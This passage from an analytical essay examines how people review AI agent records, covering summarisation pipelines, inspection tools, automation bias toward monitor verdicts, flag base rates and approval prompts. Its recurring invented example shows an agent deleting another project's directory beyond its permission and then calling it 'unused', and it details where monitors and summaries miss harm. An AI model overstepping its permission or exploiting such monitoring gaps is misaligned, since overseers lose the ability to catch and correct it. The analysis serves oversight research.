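The reading speed is the average for adults silently reading English non-fiction in Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review, *How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?* The ratio of words to tokens is a rule of thumb from OpenAI. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on a mathematical problem, and they generated 130 billion tokens. Pistillo and colleagues cite the same two sources in estimating that one person reading full-time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read that output.

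Agent records differ from non-fiction in ways that both raise and lower the estimate. Code and web addresses contain fewer ordinary words per token, and people read them more slowly, but a practised reviewer skips a page of text that the agent has already fetched twice. Checking a record, as opposed to just reading it, also requires going back to compare passages.

The mean failed run was 24,000 tokens for one model and 118,300 for another, which would take about 1.3 and 6.2 hours to read. If the 50 trajectories that people at Anthropic read each week were of average length for this collection, reading them in full would take 171 hours, or more than four working weeks for one person.

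Reviewers could save most of that time by skipping the tool results. In the failed search runs, tool results made up 49,100 tokens (2.6 hours of reading) and the agent's reasoning 15,300 (48 minutes). But the owner's name in the server case appears only in a tool result. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would learn that the agent considered the directory unused and would have no reason to doubt it.

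Reading only the end of a record is no better. Liang and colleagues marked the earliest decision that established each failure, and 45.9% of these decisions came in the final third of the run. That is more than an even spread would give, but over half came earlier. These failures were failed searches, and harmful actions may follow a different pattern.

The four annotators on that project, all members of the research team, worked with a language model. The model first proposed regions where the error might be, with reasons, and an annotator then confirmed, corrected or discarded the proposal. This made the work manageable, but only one annotator labelled each case, so the results include no measure of agreement like the kappa above. They also can't show how often someone reading without the model's suggestion would have chosen a different step.

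Models are still unreliable at this kind of search. The best system that Liang and colleagues tested, built on GPT-5.5, named the exact step in 44.9% of runs and a step within the annotators' accepted range in 58.7%. A person who checked only the step it named would look in the wrong place in about four runs out of ten. The task was also easier than safety review, because the system was told that every run had failed and the researchers had kept only failures whose cause could be identified from the record.

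### From filter to summary

The usual remedy for long records is to have models do most of the reading, as Anthropic does when it filters and summarises flagged trajectories. If the summaries are still too long to read, a model summarises them again, which is called recursive or hierarchical summarisation.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to books in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They wanted to use human feedback to train a model on a task that takes too long for people to evaluate directly. Judging a summary of a novel, for example, normally means reading the novel. They divided the task into smaller ones and used models trained on the smaller tasks to help people judge the larger ones.

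*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025), by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues at Anthropic, adapts the idea to safety monitoring. A model first summarizes each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens that record what the user wanted and any real-world effects. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern with a rating of potential harm. That rating helps determine which users' activity a person reviews.

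Combining summaries can reveal misuse that is hard to see in a single run. A request to click a button on a website may come from ordinary testing or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. One interaction looks much the same either way, but hundreds from the same user show the difference. The method also flagged attempts to buy components of explosives, although the instructions to the model had not specifically covered that behaviour.

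Members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared the first-level summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough for deciding whether an interaction was harmful. The summariser was a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current models probably do better. But even a low error rate matters when a report draws on many summaries. If 2% are seriously incomplete, a report based on 100 summaries will contain two of these on average, and the chance that all 100 are complete is only 13% (0.98¹⁰⁰, assuming the gaps are independent).

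Sumers and colleagues found the second-level reports harder to check because they contain more abstract inferences. Their reviewers read the report first and, if they agreed that it indicated misuse, opened the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. This works well for exposing false alarms but poorly for finding misses, because reviewers have no reason to open any interactions when the report on a harmful user looks harmless.

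In its August 2026 Risk Report, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic says it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps" in the pipeline that monitors its own agents. It tested the filter with five staged transcripts, but that test is too small to make up for the lack of extensive evaluations.

In the audit by Zhan and colleagues, annotators checked an automated pipeline that divided each trajectory into actions and claims and judged them. In the first round, they found discrepancies, most of them critical, in 71% of the units they reviewed. The researchers rewrote the instructions to the models, and the figure fell to about 46% in the second round and 4% in the third. If the rounds all used the same 20 trajectories, the rate for new ones may be higher than 4%. Even so, the pipeline's first version was badly wrong, and the team fixed it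 only after people had compared its output with the full records. A company that keeps changing its filters and summarisers would need to repeat that work.

Some information is lost before a model summarises anything. When Anthropic first searched its records for cybersecurity incidents during evaluations, it missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. It found them in August 2026 while preparing records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and they contained a fourth incident. Better summaries would not have helped, because nobody had included these transcripts in the search.

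### What a summary can lose

The server case shows how a summary can mislead without containing an obvious falsehood. Here is the same invented run at three levels of detail:

| Level | Text |
|---|---|
| Full record | Developer: "You can delete old results from our project." A listing gives `mkovacs` as the owner of `runs_0417`. Agent: "Nobody has opened `runs_0417` since April, so it is unused." The agent deletes it. |
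| Summary of the run | The developer asked for disk space and allowed the agent to delete old results. The agent identified unused directories and deleted them, freeing 210 GB. |
| Summary of the week's summaries | Routine disk maintenance at users' request. |

The summary of the run omits the listing, which seemed unimportant because the agent ignored the owner column. It also drops "from our project", the words that determine whether the developer had allowed this deletion, and repeats the agent's conclusion that the directory was unused as if someone had verified it. The next level of summary omits the deletion itself.

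A rater who compared the first summary with the record might well call it "mostly" accurate and complete, because a missing phrase looks minor to someone who doesn't yet know that the deletion did damage. Sumers and colleagues used that grade for minor deficiencies and counted it as sufficient.

Such details are unlikely to survive when a summary reduces 65,100 tokens to 300, or one token for every 217 in the original. The summariser has to choose what matters from the same record in which the agent found nothing wrong.

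Repeating the agent's account of its own aims as fact is the hardest of these errors to avoid, because a reviewer often needs that account to help judge whether the agent made a mistake or meant to destroy the results. But the account is evidence only of what the agent wrote. If the summary says that "the agent deleted the directory because it was unused", the reviewer can't separate the agent's belief from the facts. "The agent wrote that the directory was unused; it did not check the owner" is only a few words longer and keeps them separate. Asif and colleagues make a similar separation when they score their simulations. They rely on the tools the agent ran and the changes that followed, and use models to interpret what those records leave unclear.

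Summaries of coding runs also seem better at describing the steps an agent took than at showing whether it succeeded. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) compared model-written summaries with the original task descriptions and the code changes the agents submitted. The code changes showed success or failure most directly. The comparison used an automated measure of text similarity and involved no human readers, but it is plausible that reviewers who want to know what a run did to the codebase should open the code change as well as the summary.

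### Tools for inspecting a run

A company can make the record easier to search instead of shortening it. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a chain of icons, one for each action, grouped by subtask. Hovering over an icon shows the action's inputs and outputs, and selecting it opens the matching part of the log. A user can start from this overview and open the details only where something looks wrong.

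*AgentGUI* (2026) reports a small experiment on how much a purpose-built interface helps. Eight people each examined one run in the new interface and a different run in a dashboard. They answered 93% of questions correctly with the interface and 80% with the dashboard. They were also faster with the interface on all five kinds of question, although the difference was statistically significant for only two. They took 59 seconds less to work out where the run had spent its time and 74 seconds less to answer questions about the files it had produced.

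That is a large improvement, though it comes from only eight people. They answered faster, and their share of wrong answers fell from 20% to 7%. A reviewer who finds the deletion sooner has more time to think about it.

However, the AgentGUI questions asked participants to find information in the record. Safety reviewers also have to decide whether the agent was allowed to do what it did. Someone could answer every lookup question correctly without noticing that `runs_0417` belonged to another project. The tool's developers also conducted the test.

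A display designed for debugging can even draw attention away from harm. VibeTrace marks failed actions in red, uses icon size to show how long an action took, and lets users filter for steps that use many tokens. These features suit someone whose agent is slow or stuck. But a successful deletion isn't marked in red, and it may take only a second and use few tokens, so the reviewer of the server case would probably look somewhere else first.

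*From Review to Reuse* (2026) comes closer to safety review, because its participants assessed completed runs that contained real errors. The prompt had left out or misstated part of the task in two of the five runs, and the agent had misread or failed to follow the prompt in the other three. Participants reviewed the runs with or without a diagram of the steps and the data passing between them. Users seem to need this kind of help, since respondents to the paper's survey of 42 regular users of AI agents described trouble understanding what an agent had done, verifying its results and locating its errors.

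However, a language model draws that diagram from the tool calls that are relevant to the task. Automatic checks make sure that the steps connect properly, but they can't confirm that every action is included. This is acceptable for a user who wants to run the same task again, but it is a serious weakness for a safety reviewer, because the diagram may leave out anything the agent did outside its task.

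The tool described in *Atlas* (2026) also interprets the run for the reader. It divides long research runs into cards that explain what the agent did and why, and it shows which options the agent pursued, put off or ruled out. Fourteen people used it on runs that averaged 84 minutes and 170 artifacts, such as papers and notes. They had chosen the research goals themselves, so they already knew what each run was supposed to achieve, which a safety employee would have to learn from the record. The cards include the agent's recorded reasons, which help readers follow a run but carry the risk described above.

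*From Watching to Steering* takes the opposite position and aims for a display that shows observable actions "rather than agent-generated narratives". That is the better default for safety review. A reviewer can still open the agent's explanation, but only after seeing what the agent did.

Other experiments provide weaker evidence about detection. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), six people described the errors they found in two failed runs. Participants received a summary of those errors before the second part of the study, so that part can't show whether they would have found the errors unaided. *TraceView* (2026) asked five computer science researchers how clear and useful they found a viewer for program-repair agents, but did not test their accuracy.

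*ReTrace* (2025) turned the written reasoning of AI models into interactive diagrams, and participants reported less mental effort with the diagrams than with the raw text. One compared the raw text to a book without chapters. Lower effort could help a reviewer keep going through a long queue, but it could also make them feel finished too soon. Effort ratings don't distinguish between these effects.

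*From Actions to Words* (2025) measures how much people like a summary separately from what they learn from it. It compares written summaries with video highlights of three simple agents in a grid-based puzzle. Participants rate the summaries, then try to match each one to its agent: one that pursues the goal, one that is short-sighted, or one that acts at random. This tests whether a summary conveys an agent's general habits, so a summary could pass and still omit the one step a safety reviewer needs to see.

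None of these experiments measures how often people catch a harmful action from a summary compared with the full record. The experiment in *AgentGUI* suggests that a good interface helps people find things they have been told to look for, but it is still unclear whether it helps them notice something unexpected.

### Linked summaries or full reading

A summary that links each statement to the supporting passage in the raw record is a compromise between reading everything and trusting the summariser. Sumers and colleagues asked their model for such citations so that reviewers could confirm its conclusions.

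Reading a 300-token summary takes about a minute, and reading three linked passages of 1,000 tokens each takes another nine or ten. That is roughly 10 minutes a case, compared with 3.4 hours to read the average failed search run in full. In a 40-hour week, one person could read about 12 such runs in full, or about 230 summaries with their linked passages.

On those numbers, reading linked summaries catches more harmful cases than reading full records, even if summaries are much worse at revealing harm. Suppose that a full reading catches 90% of harmful cases and that every case is equally likely to be harmful. Reading 230 summaries would then catch more than reading 12 full records, as long as the summaries revealed at least 5% of the harmful cases. But cases aren't equally likely to be harmful if a good filter has already ranked the queue. When most of the harm is in the top 12 cases, reading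 those 12 in full is the better use of the week.

The main weakness of links is that they lead only to what the summary mentions, so they protect against false statements much better than against omissions. A reviewer who followed the link on "unused" would find the agent's unsupported claim and could discover that the directory was actually in use. But no link would lead to the owner's name, because the summary doesn't mention the owner.

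Reading some passages at random, as Anthropic's reviewers did with random interactions, helps when the harm is widespread. If 20 of a run's 73 messages contain something wrong, a random sample of 10 has a 97% chance of including at least one of them. If only one message does, such as one with a single deletion, the chance is 14%.

A company can reduce omissions more reliably by giving reviewers some parts of the record unsummarised. The user's instructions are the obvious choice, because they often determine whether the agent had permission and can be very short. In the failed search runs, tool results and reasoning made up all but about 700 of the 65,100 tokens, so the user's question would have taken at most a minute or two to read. In the server case, summarising the developer's 12-word message saves almost no reading time and loses the phrase "from our project".

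An ordinary program could also list every action that deletes files, sends data or changes permissions, with the tool's response beside it. The list would include the deletion of `runs_0417`, and it wouldn't depend on a model's judgment of what matters. But an agent can run a script whose name gives no hint that it deletes anything, and the reviewer would then have to read the script to find out. The list also wouldn't show who owned `runs_0417` unless someone had added that information.

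Full reading is slow, but it can reveal harm that nobody thought to put on a list. A person three hours into a log may still overlook the owner column as easily as a model does. Full reading makes most sense when a miss would do the most harm, such as when an action can't be undone, and when the summary and the raw passages disagree.

Companies can use both methods in the same queue. With the estimates above, one reviewer could go through 50 linked summaries in about 9 hours and spend the remaining 31 hours reading nine runs in full. Most of the nine should be the cases that looked worst, but it would be worth choosing one or two at random from those the reviewer cleared on the summary alone, because a full reading could reveal harmful actions that the company would otherwise have recorded as harmless.

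## Deferring to the monitor's verdict

Before reviewers open a record, they usually know that a monitor has flagged the run, and most cases come with a severity level or a few sentences about the suspicious part. Automation bias is the tendency to follow such a verdict instead of checking the evidence. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss problems that the automation did not flag (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026).

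Both errors could happen in the server case, where the agent deleted `runs_0417` although the developer had allowed it to delete only results from one project. If the monitor rates the deletion as low severity and adds "routine clean-up, authorised by the user", a reviewer who accepts the note makes an error of commission. If the monitor misses the deletion and flags an odd-looking but harmless command at step 22, a reviewer who checks only that step and closes the case makes an error of omission. In both cases, the company records the run as harmless. A reviewer can also make an error of commission by accepting a false alarm, for example by stopping useful work because the monitor wrongly labelled a permitted deletion destructive.

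### Wrong advice and silent automation

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students did a simulated flight task that included watching gauges. Some had a computer aid that announced when something needed attention and recommended a response. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, while the gauges were always right.

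When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded to the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended the wrong response, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

The students without an aid had to watch the gauges themselves and noticed almost everything, while the others relied on the aid to watch for them. Companies create the same reliance on a monitor when they send people only flagged runs, and a reviewer may do the same within a run by reading only the flagged step.

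A later review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), found the problem in experts as well as novices, which suggests it isn't limited to students in a simulator. They concluded that neither practice nor instructions reliably prevent it. According to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they argue that people have limited attention to divide between tasks and are especially likely to skip an independent check when under mental load. A reviewer with a queue of long trajectories is under that load for most of the week.

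Medical image reading is a closer parallel to safety review, because specialists look for rare and serious problems while seeing a machine's assessment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

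| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced group did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still misclassified over half of the images. The opening run of correct suggestions probably encouraged trust. Reviewers of agent actions, by contrast, usually see mostly false flags.

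Automated help can make skilled people worse. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professional mammography readers interpreted cases with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers became significantly less likely to detect difficult cancers when they used the tool. They may have looked less carefully at areas it had left unmarked, which would be an error of omission. Six readers are a small group, but the result suggests that a machine's second opinion can lead a good reviewer to miss things they would have found alone.

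### Advice from language models

A language model can explain its verdict in fluent prose, which may make a wrong verdict more convincing. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes five experiments, with 3,132 participants, in which Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro tested how people respond to deliberately wrong AI suggestions. Participants answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. Those who saw the suggestions were much less willing to admit ignorance, their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones weakened the effect only slightly.

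The drop in "I don't know" answers is a particular concern for agent review. A safety employee who can't tell whether `mkovacs` belongs to the developer's project should ask somebody, but a confident note from the monitor could make asking seem unnecessary.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Anthropic researchers Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin, tested professionals who worked with an agent on a longer task. The company summarises the experiment in *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). Fifty analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farmers' cooperative and recommend whether to expand it. They had to choose how to measure productivity, how to compare farms, which farms to include and how to weight the data. Each choice had two reasonable options.

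The researchers used a coin toss to decide which option the agent would favour, without telling the analysts. The agent had to argue for that option without distorting the data, and to change its position if the evidence went against it. On average, analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the rate for each choice: 92% for the productivity measure, 90% for the weighting, 82% for the comparison method and 81% for the farms to include.

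Without any influence from the agent, about 50% of choices would have matched the coin toss. With an 86% match, analysts chose an option 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% of the time when the agent favoured the other, a difference of 72 percentage points. The result would be the same if the agent had decided 72% of the choices and the analysts had made the rest on their own, matching the agent half the time by chance.

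The coin toss is the experiment's control, since every agent favoured one option and no group used a neutral agent. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that another 11 analysts worked without AI, but they had chosen to do so and had less experience on average. Six of these 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used the agent. The agent may have helped, but differences between the groups could account for some or all of the gap.

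Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent argued its case. They changed their choice 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% when it agreed. If the coin toss made the agent disagree with half of these preferences, their final choices matched the agent's about 77% of the time (the average of 60% and 94%). Analysts who hadn't stated a preference must then have followed the agent in more than 86% of their choices. Forming a view first may give some protection against deferring to the agent, although analysts with firmer views may have been more likely to state one.

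Few of the analysts acknowledged this influence. Mediafax reports that 77% used the agent's arguments in at least one written answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% said explicitly where the arguments came from. 52% considered the final recommendation more their own judgement than the agent's. Companies can't rely on reviewers to report when a monitor has influenced them.

The agent had less effect on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme to all the farms, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured the opposite. TecnoAndroid reports a one-tailed p-value of 0.037 without adjustment and 0.069 in the main model, which adjusted for some of the analysts' characteristics. The second is above the conventional threshold of 0.05, so the evidence for an effect at this stage is weak. According to Obozrevatel, analysts by then had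 numerical results and a target for the improvement in productivity. A rule fixed in advance might similarly limit a monitor's influence. For example, a reviewer applying the rule that deleting anything outside the named project is unauthorised has less room to be swayed than one asked whether a deletion was reasonable.

The analysts chose reasonably but were much less independent than they believed. A coin toss had selected the argument each analyst heard, and most would probably have accepted the opposite argument if the toss had selected it. Agreeing didn't make them less accurate, because both options were defensible. TecnoAndroid also points out that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument doesn't in itself mean giving up one's independence.

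The experiment tested an agent's advice, not a monitor's flag. The agent had worked with the analyst throughout the task and could answer objections, while a monitor usually gives a short verdict on another agent's work. UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* also reports Anthropic's acknowledgment that the study covered only one task and that the company had deliberately configured the agents to support an option. The result applies most directly to a user who relies on an agent's account of what it did. It makes similar deference to monitors plausible, but the 86% figure does not estimate how often safety employees accept a flag.

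### Following a monitor for good reason

A reviewer should often follow a monitor that is more accurate than they are. For example, a safety employee who knows little about database security will make fewer mistakes by accepting a good monitor's verdict than by guessing. A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't prove automation bias, which is a failure to distinguish the monitor's right verdicts from its wrong ones.

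Three hypothetical reviewers each judge 100 trajectories as harmful or harmless. The monitor's verdict is right for 80 of them.

| Reviewer | Follows right verdicts | Follows wrong verdicts | Agrees overall | Judges correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 80 |
| Ben | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 68 |
| Chloe | 76 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 84% | 88 |

Ana accepts every verdict, so the company pays for a reviewer but gets only the monitor's accuracy. Ben overrules the monitor 20 times, but he is as likely to do so when it is right as when it is wrong, so he would be more accurate if he accepted every verdict too. Chloe overrules the monitor slightly less often than Ben, yet she corrects 12 of its 20 errors and introduces only four.

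A simple measure of the difference is the share of right verdicts a reviewer follows minus the share of wrong verdicts they follow. It is zero for Ana and Ben and 55 percentage points for Chloe (95% minus 40%). The company should also report misses and false alarms separately, because a missed act of sabotage may do far more harm than an unnecessary investigation. The company can calculate these figures only if someone has established which verdicts were right.

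Researchers can separate useful reliance from harmful deference by recording people's judgement before and after they see the advice. They measure useful reliance by how often people who were initially wrong switch after seeing correct advice, and harmful deference by how often people who were initially right switch after seeing wrong advice.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) applies this before-and-after approach to pathology. Experts estimated whether the percentage of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then judged it again with AI advice. Across the 560 second assessments, they changed their answer to match the advice only 67 times. They corrected a wrong answer in 29 of those cases and gave up a correct one in 38, a net loss of nine correct answers.

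The paper gives an automation bias rate of about 7%, or 38 of 560 cases. Those 560 include cases in which the advice was right or the expert had already made a mistake, so the rate understates how often experts abandoned a correct judgement when the advice was wrong. If the expert started out right and the advice was wrong in 100 cases, the rate of harmful deference would be 38%; with 300 such cases, it would be 13%. Time pressure didn't change the 7% rate, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

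Training that reduces deference doesn't necessarily improve judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. The cadets followed incorrect advice from an AI decision-support system in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the public. But they didn't seem to be similarly better at accepting correct advice. A company that tested its reviewers only with wrong verdicts could reward them for disagreeing with the monitor even when it's right. The experiment tested only errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, so it doesn't show whether the cadets would have noticed a problem that the system hadn't mentioned.

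Reviewers can adjust their trust sensibly only if they know how reliable the monitor is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants had introductory trials, with feedback, in which an adviser argued for the correct answer either every time or half the time. Safety employees often get no comparable introduction. They may never learn whether a run they cleared was harmful, so a wrong verdict they accepted looks like another success for the monitor.

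### Dismissing flags because most are false

A reviewer can also trust the monitor too little. Human factors researchers call this disuse, and *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often cause it. In agent review, disuse means clearing flags without a proper look because previous ones turned out harmless. This is separate from the loss of attention caused by repeated approval prompts, since a fully alert reviewer could still conclude that checking flags is a waste of time.

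Low prevalence makes that conclusion tempting even when the monitor is quite accurate. Assume that one action in 10,000 is harmful, and that the monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. A million actions then produce:

| | Actions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

The share of flags that are right is 90 ÷ 10,089, or 0.89%. In general, if p is the prevalence, c the share of harmful actions the monitor flags and f the share of harmless actions it flags, then:

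share of flags that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

A reviewer who cleared every flag without reading it would be right more than 99% of the time but would miss all 90 harmful actions. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to judge reviewers when harmful actions are rare.

A flag is still informative, even though more than 99% of flags are wrong. It raises the chance that an action is harmful from 0.01% to 0.89%. Only 10 of the 989,911 unflagged actions are harmful, or about one in 99,000, so a flagged action is nearly 900 times as likely to be harmful as an unflagged one. The sensible response to a flag is to look at the evidence without assuming that the action is harmful.

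At 10 minutes a flag, a reviewer would spend about 19 hours for each harmful action among the flags. If the reviewer recognised 70% of harmful actions, that would rise to about 27 hours for each one recognised. That might be well worth it to prevent sabotage of a training run, but far too long to spend protecting temporary files that have a backup.

Reviewers who take every flag seriously will raise false alarms of their own. Suppose they recognise 63 of the 90 harmful actions (70%) and misjudge about 500 of the 9,999 harmless ones (5%). Only 63 of their 563 "harmful" verdicts, or 11%, would be right. The company should therefore check again before it treats a reviewer's verdict as proof of sabotage. This second check is much more manageable because it covers 563 cases instead of 10,089.

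If the monitor flagged all 100 harmful actions, the share of correct flags would rise only from 0.89% to 0.99%. For half the flags to be correct, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.009%. The automatic filter that follows the monitor is also meant to reduce false alarms.

The calculation also gives a rough check for deference. If under 1% of unfiltered flags are right, accurate reviewers should clear about 99% of them, and a team that upheld a third would almost certainly be accepting wrong verdicts. Setting a benchmark is harder after filtering, because the company may not know how many harmful cases remain in the queue. A low rate of upheld flags doesn't prove that reviewers are careful, since a reviewer who dismisses every flag will also have a low rate.

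### Five changed verdicts in a thousand

People who check automated labels often report how many they changed. That number is easy to collect, but a large audit of agent trajectories shows that it is hard to interpret.

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 1,000 simulated trajectories for testing monitors. Software planned each trajectory to be safe or unsafe, generated the conversation and the agent's actions, and removed examples that failed automatic checks. Five reviewers from the research team then inspected the whole collection. Two reviewers independently checked each trajectory and its labels, and a third settled disagreements.

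They changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict for only five of the 1,000 trajectories (0.5%), four from unsafe to safe and one from safe to unsafe. The final collection contained 503 safe and 497 unsafe trajectories.

One plausible explanation is that the labels were already accurate. The software had planned each outcome in advance, and the automatic checks had removed many poor examples. The reviewers also knew the subject, and the trajectories averaged only nine turns and about 4,000 tokens, which made them far easier to read in full than the failed search runs that averaged 65,100 tokens.

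The other explanation is anchoring, where seeing an answer first biases a person's own judgement towards it. The reviewers saw the existing label and asked whether the trajectory supported it. If the label was "safe", they might have looked for reasons to agree and stopped when they found some. Having two reviewers gives limited protection, because the same label can bias both in the same direction.

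The number of changes can't separate these explanations. If reviewers never alter a correct label, then:

labels changed = wrong labels × chance that reviewers correct a wrong label

Five changes could mean that the reviewers corrected all five wrong labels, or that they corrected five of 50 wrong labels and missed the other 45.

The more detailed labels provide some weak evidence of anchoring. For each unsafe trajectory, the reviewers also checked a label for the "failure mode", or kind of unsafe behaviour, and revised 67 of these, about 13%. In a separate exercise, three annotators independently labelled 50 unsafe trajectories and disagreed with the audited failure-mode labels 33% of the time. People were thus more than twice as likely to choose a different label when they labelled trajectories themselves as when they checked an existing label.

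There is an innocent explanation for this too. Li and colleagues say that some of the collection's 14 failure categories have similar meanings, so a reviewer may rightly leave a defensible label alone even if they would have picked another. The annotators in the second exercise could also have made more mistakes than the auditors. Because these annotators labelled only unsafe trajectories, their work can't be used to check the 0.5% figure.

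New reviewers could check the labels by judging 200 of the trajectories without seeing the original verdicts, and someone else could settle any disagreements without knowing which verdict was the original. If 5% of the labels were wrong, the sample would contain about 10 errors. If nearly all of the labels were right, most disagreements would turn out to be the new reviewers' mistakes. A company could check its own monitor's verdicts the same way, especially those that reviewers had accepted quickly.

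### Changing how reviewers see a verdict

Companies control when reviewers see the monitor's verdict and how much detail comes with it. The server case could reach a reviewer in any of these forms:

| Display | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Verdict with a score | "Severity 2 of 10. Routine clean-up, authorised by the user." |
| Evidence without a score | The developer's message allowing the deletion of "old results from our project"; the listing that names `mkovacs` as owner; the command that deletes `runs_0417` |
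| Own judgement first | The developer's message and a list of deletions, followed by a box for the reviewer's verdict; the monitor's verdict appears once the reviewer has answered |

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice has the best experimental support. It is a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they can accept advice, and *Trusting the Tool* reports that such designs reduce over-reliance. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several of them in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI system's help. The forcing designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so companies shouldn't choose a display by asking reviewers which one they like.

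People who make an initial judgement can still abandon it afterwards. The analysts in Anthropic's experiment gave up a stated preference in 60% of cases where the agent disagreed. The pathologists changed their minds much less often, but more than half of their changes were for the worse. But deciding first also leaves a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the verdict. The company can then ask for a reason whenever the reviewer switches and, once it knows which answer was right, count helpful and harmful changes.

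Hiding the verdict is harder in a queue that contains only flagged runs, because reviewers can infer that a monitor flagged every run they see. The company could weaken this signal by mixing in some unflagged runs. With the prevalence assumed above, these would almost never contain harm, so reviewers would spend hours on them and find almost nothing. A few might still be worth adding, because they are the only runs in the queue where reviewers could find something the monitor missed entirely.

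Reviewers can also infer the monitor's verdict from a run's place in the queue if the most alarming runs always come first. A company could use scores to choose the week's 50 cases, then show them to reviewers in random order. That works for routine after-the-fact review, but if an agent is still causing damage, its case has to go first.

If reviewers saw the evidence without a score, they would have no number to accept without thinking. *Trusting the Tool* cites a systematic review of clinical decision support which found that automation bias depends on how advice is presented and how hard it is to check. The review gives some reason to expect the change to help, but it didn't test agent monitors.

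The monitor's opinion can still influence the reviewer through the evidence the monitor selects. A monitor that classified the deletion as routine would probably quote "you can delete old results" and leave out the listing with the owner's name. Similarly, the developers studied by Tufano and colleagues commented mainly on places an automated review had pointed to. The user's full instructions and an automatic list of deletions help here, as they do with gaps in a summary, because the monitor doesn't choose them.

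*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this reduction with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Explanations did little for easy mazes, but they reduced over-reliance in harder ones, where following the explanation took much less work than finding the route.

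An explanation from the monitor is more useful when a reviewer can easily check it. If the explanation is "The listing at step 20 gives `mkovacs` as the owner", the reviewer can open step 20 and see whether it is true. "The agent's behaviour is consistent with normal maintenance" sounds equally reasonable, but a reviewer might have to read the whole run to test it. Fluent wording can make an explanation seem more credible without making it easier to check.

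A monitor could also present the strongest argument for each side. In the server case, one argument would be that the developer had permitted the deletion of old results, and the other would be that the permission covered only one project. The analysts in Anthropic's experiment heard an argument for only one option, so a balanced presentation might have influenced them less. But two arguments take longer to read than one, and if the monitor missed the owner's name, neither argument would include it.

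Telling reviewers to ignore the monitor is a poor solution because they would also lose its correct warnings. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found this trade-off in AI judges. A false claim about an earlier screening could change a judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence, and suppressing the influence of such claims could also remove helpful corrections. People may respond differently, but the result is directly relevant to companies that use a second model to summarise flagged runs. If that model sees a mistaken verdict from the monitor, it may repeat the mistake in its summary, and the reviewer will see what look like two independent opinions in agreement. A company can avoid this by giving the second model the run's record without the monitor's verdict.

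## Approving actions before they run

Reviewing an action before it runs lets a user prevent harm that someone reading the record afterwards can only try to repair. This works only if the user recognises a dangerous command. Users who answer permission prompts usually have no monitor's verdict to defer to, and they see a single command with no sign of whether it is riskier than the fifty before it.

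### What the user sees

In the server case, the agent decides to delete `runs_0417` and writes the command. The software that runs the agent holds the command back and compares it with a set of rules. Agents can often read files without asking, but no rule allows this deletion, so the software pauses the agent and shows the developer a prompt like this one:

```
Allow this command?

  rm -rf /shared/results/runs_0417

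  1. Yes
  2. Yes, and don't ask again for commands like this
  3. No
```

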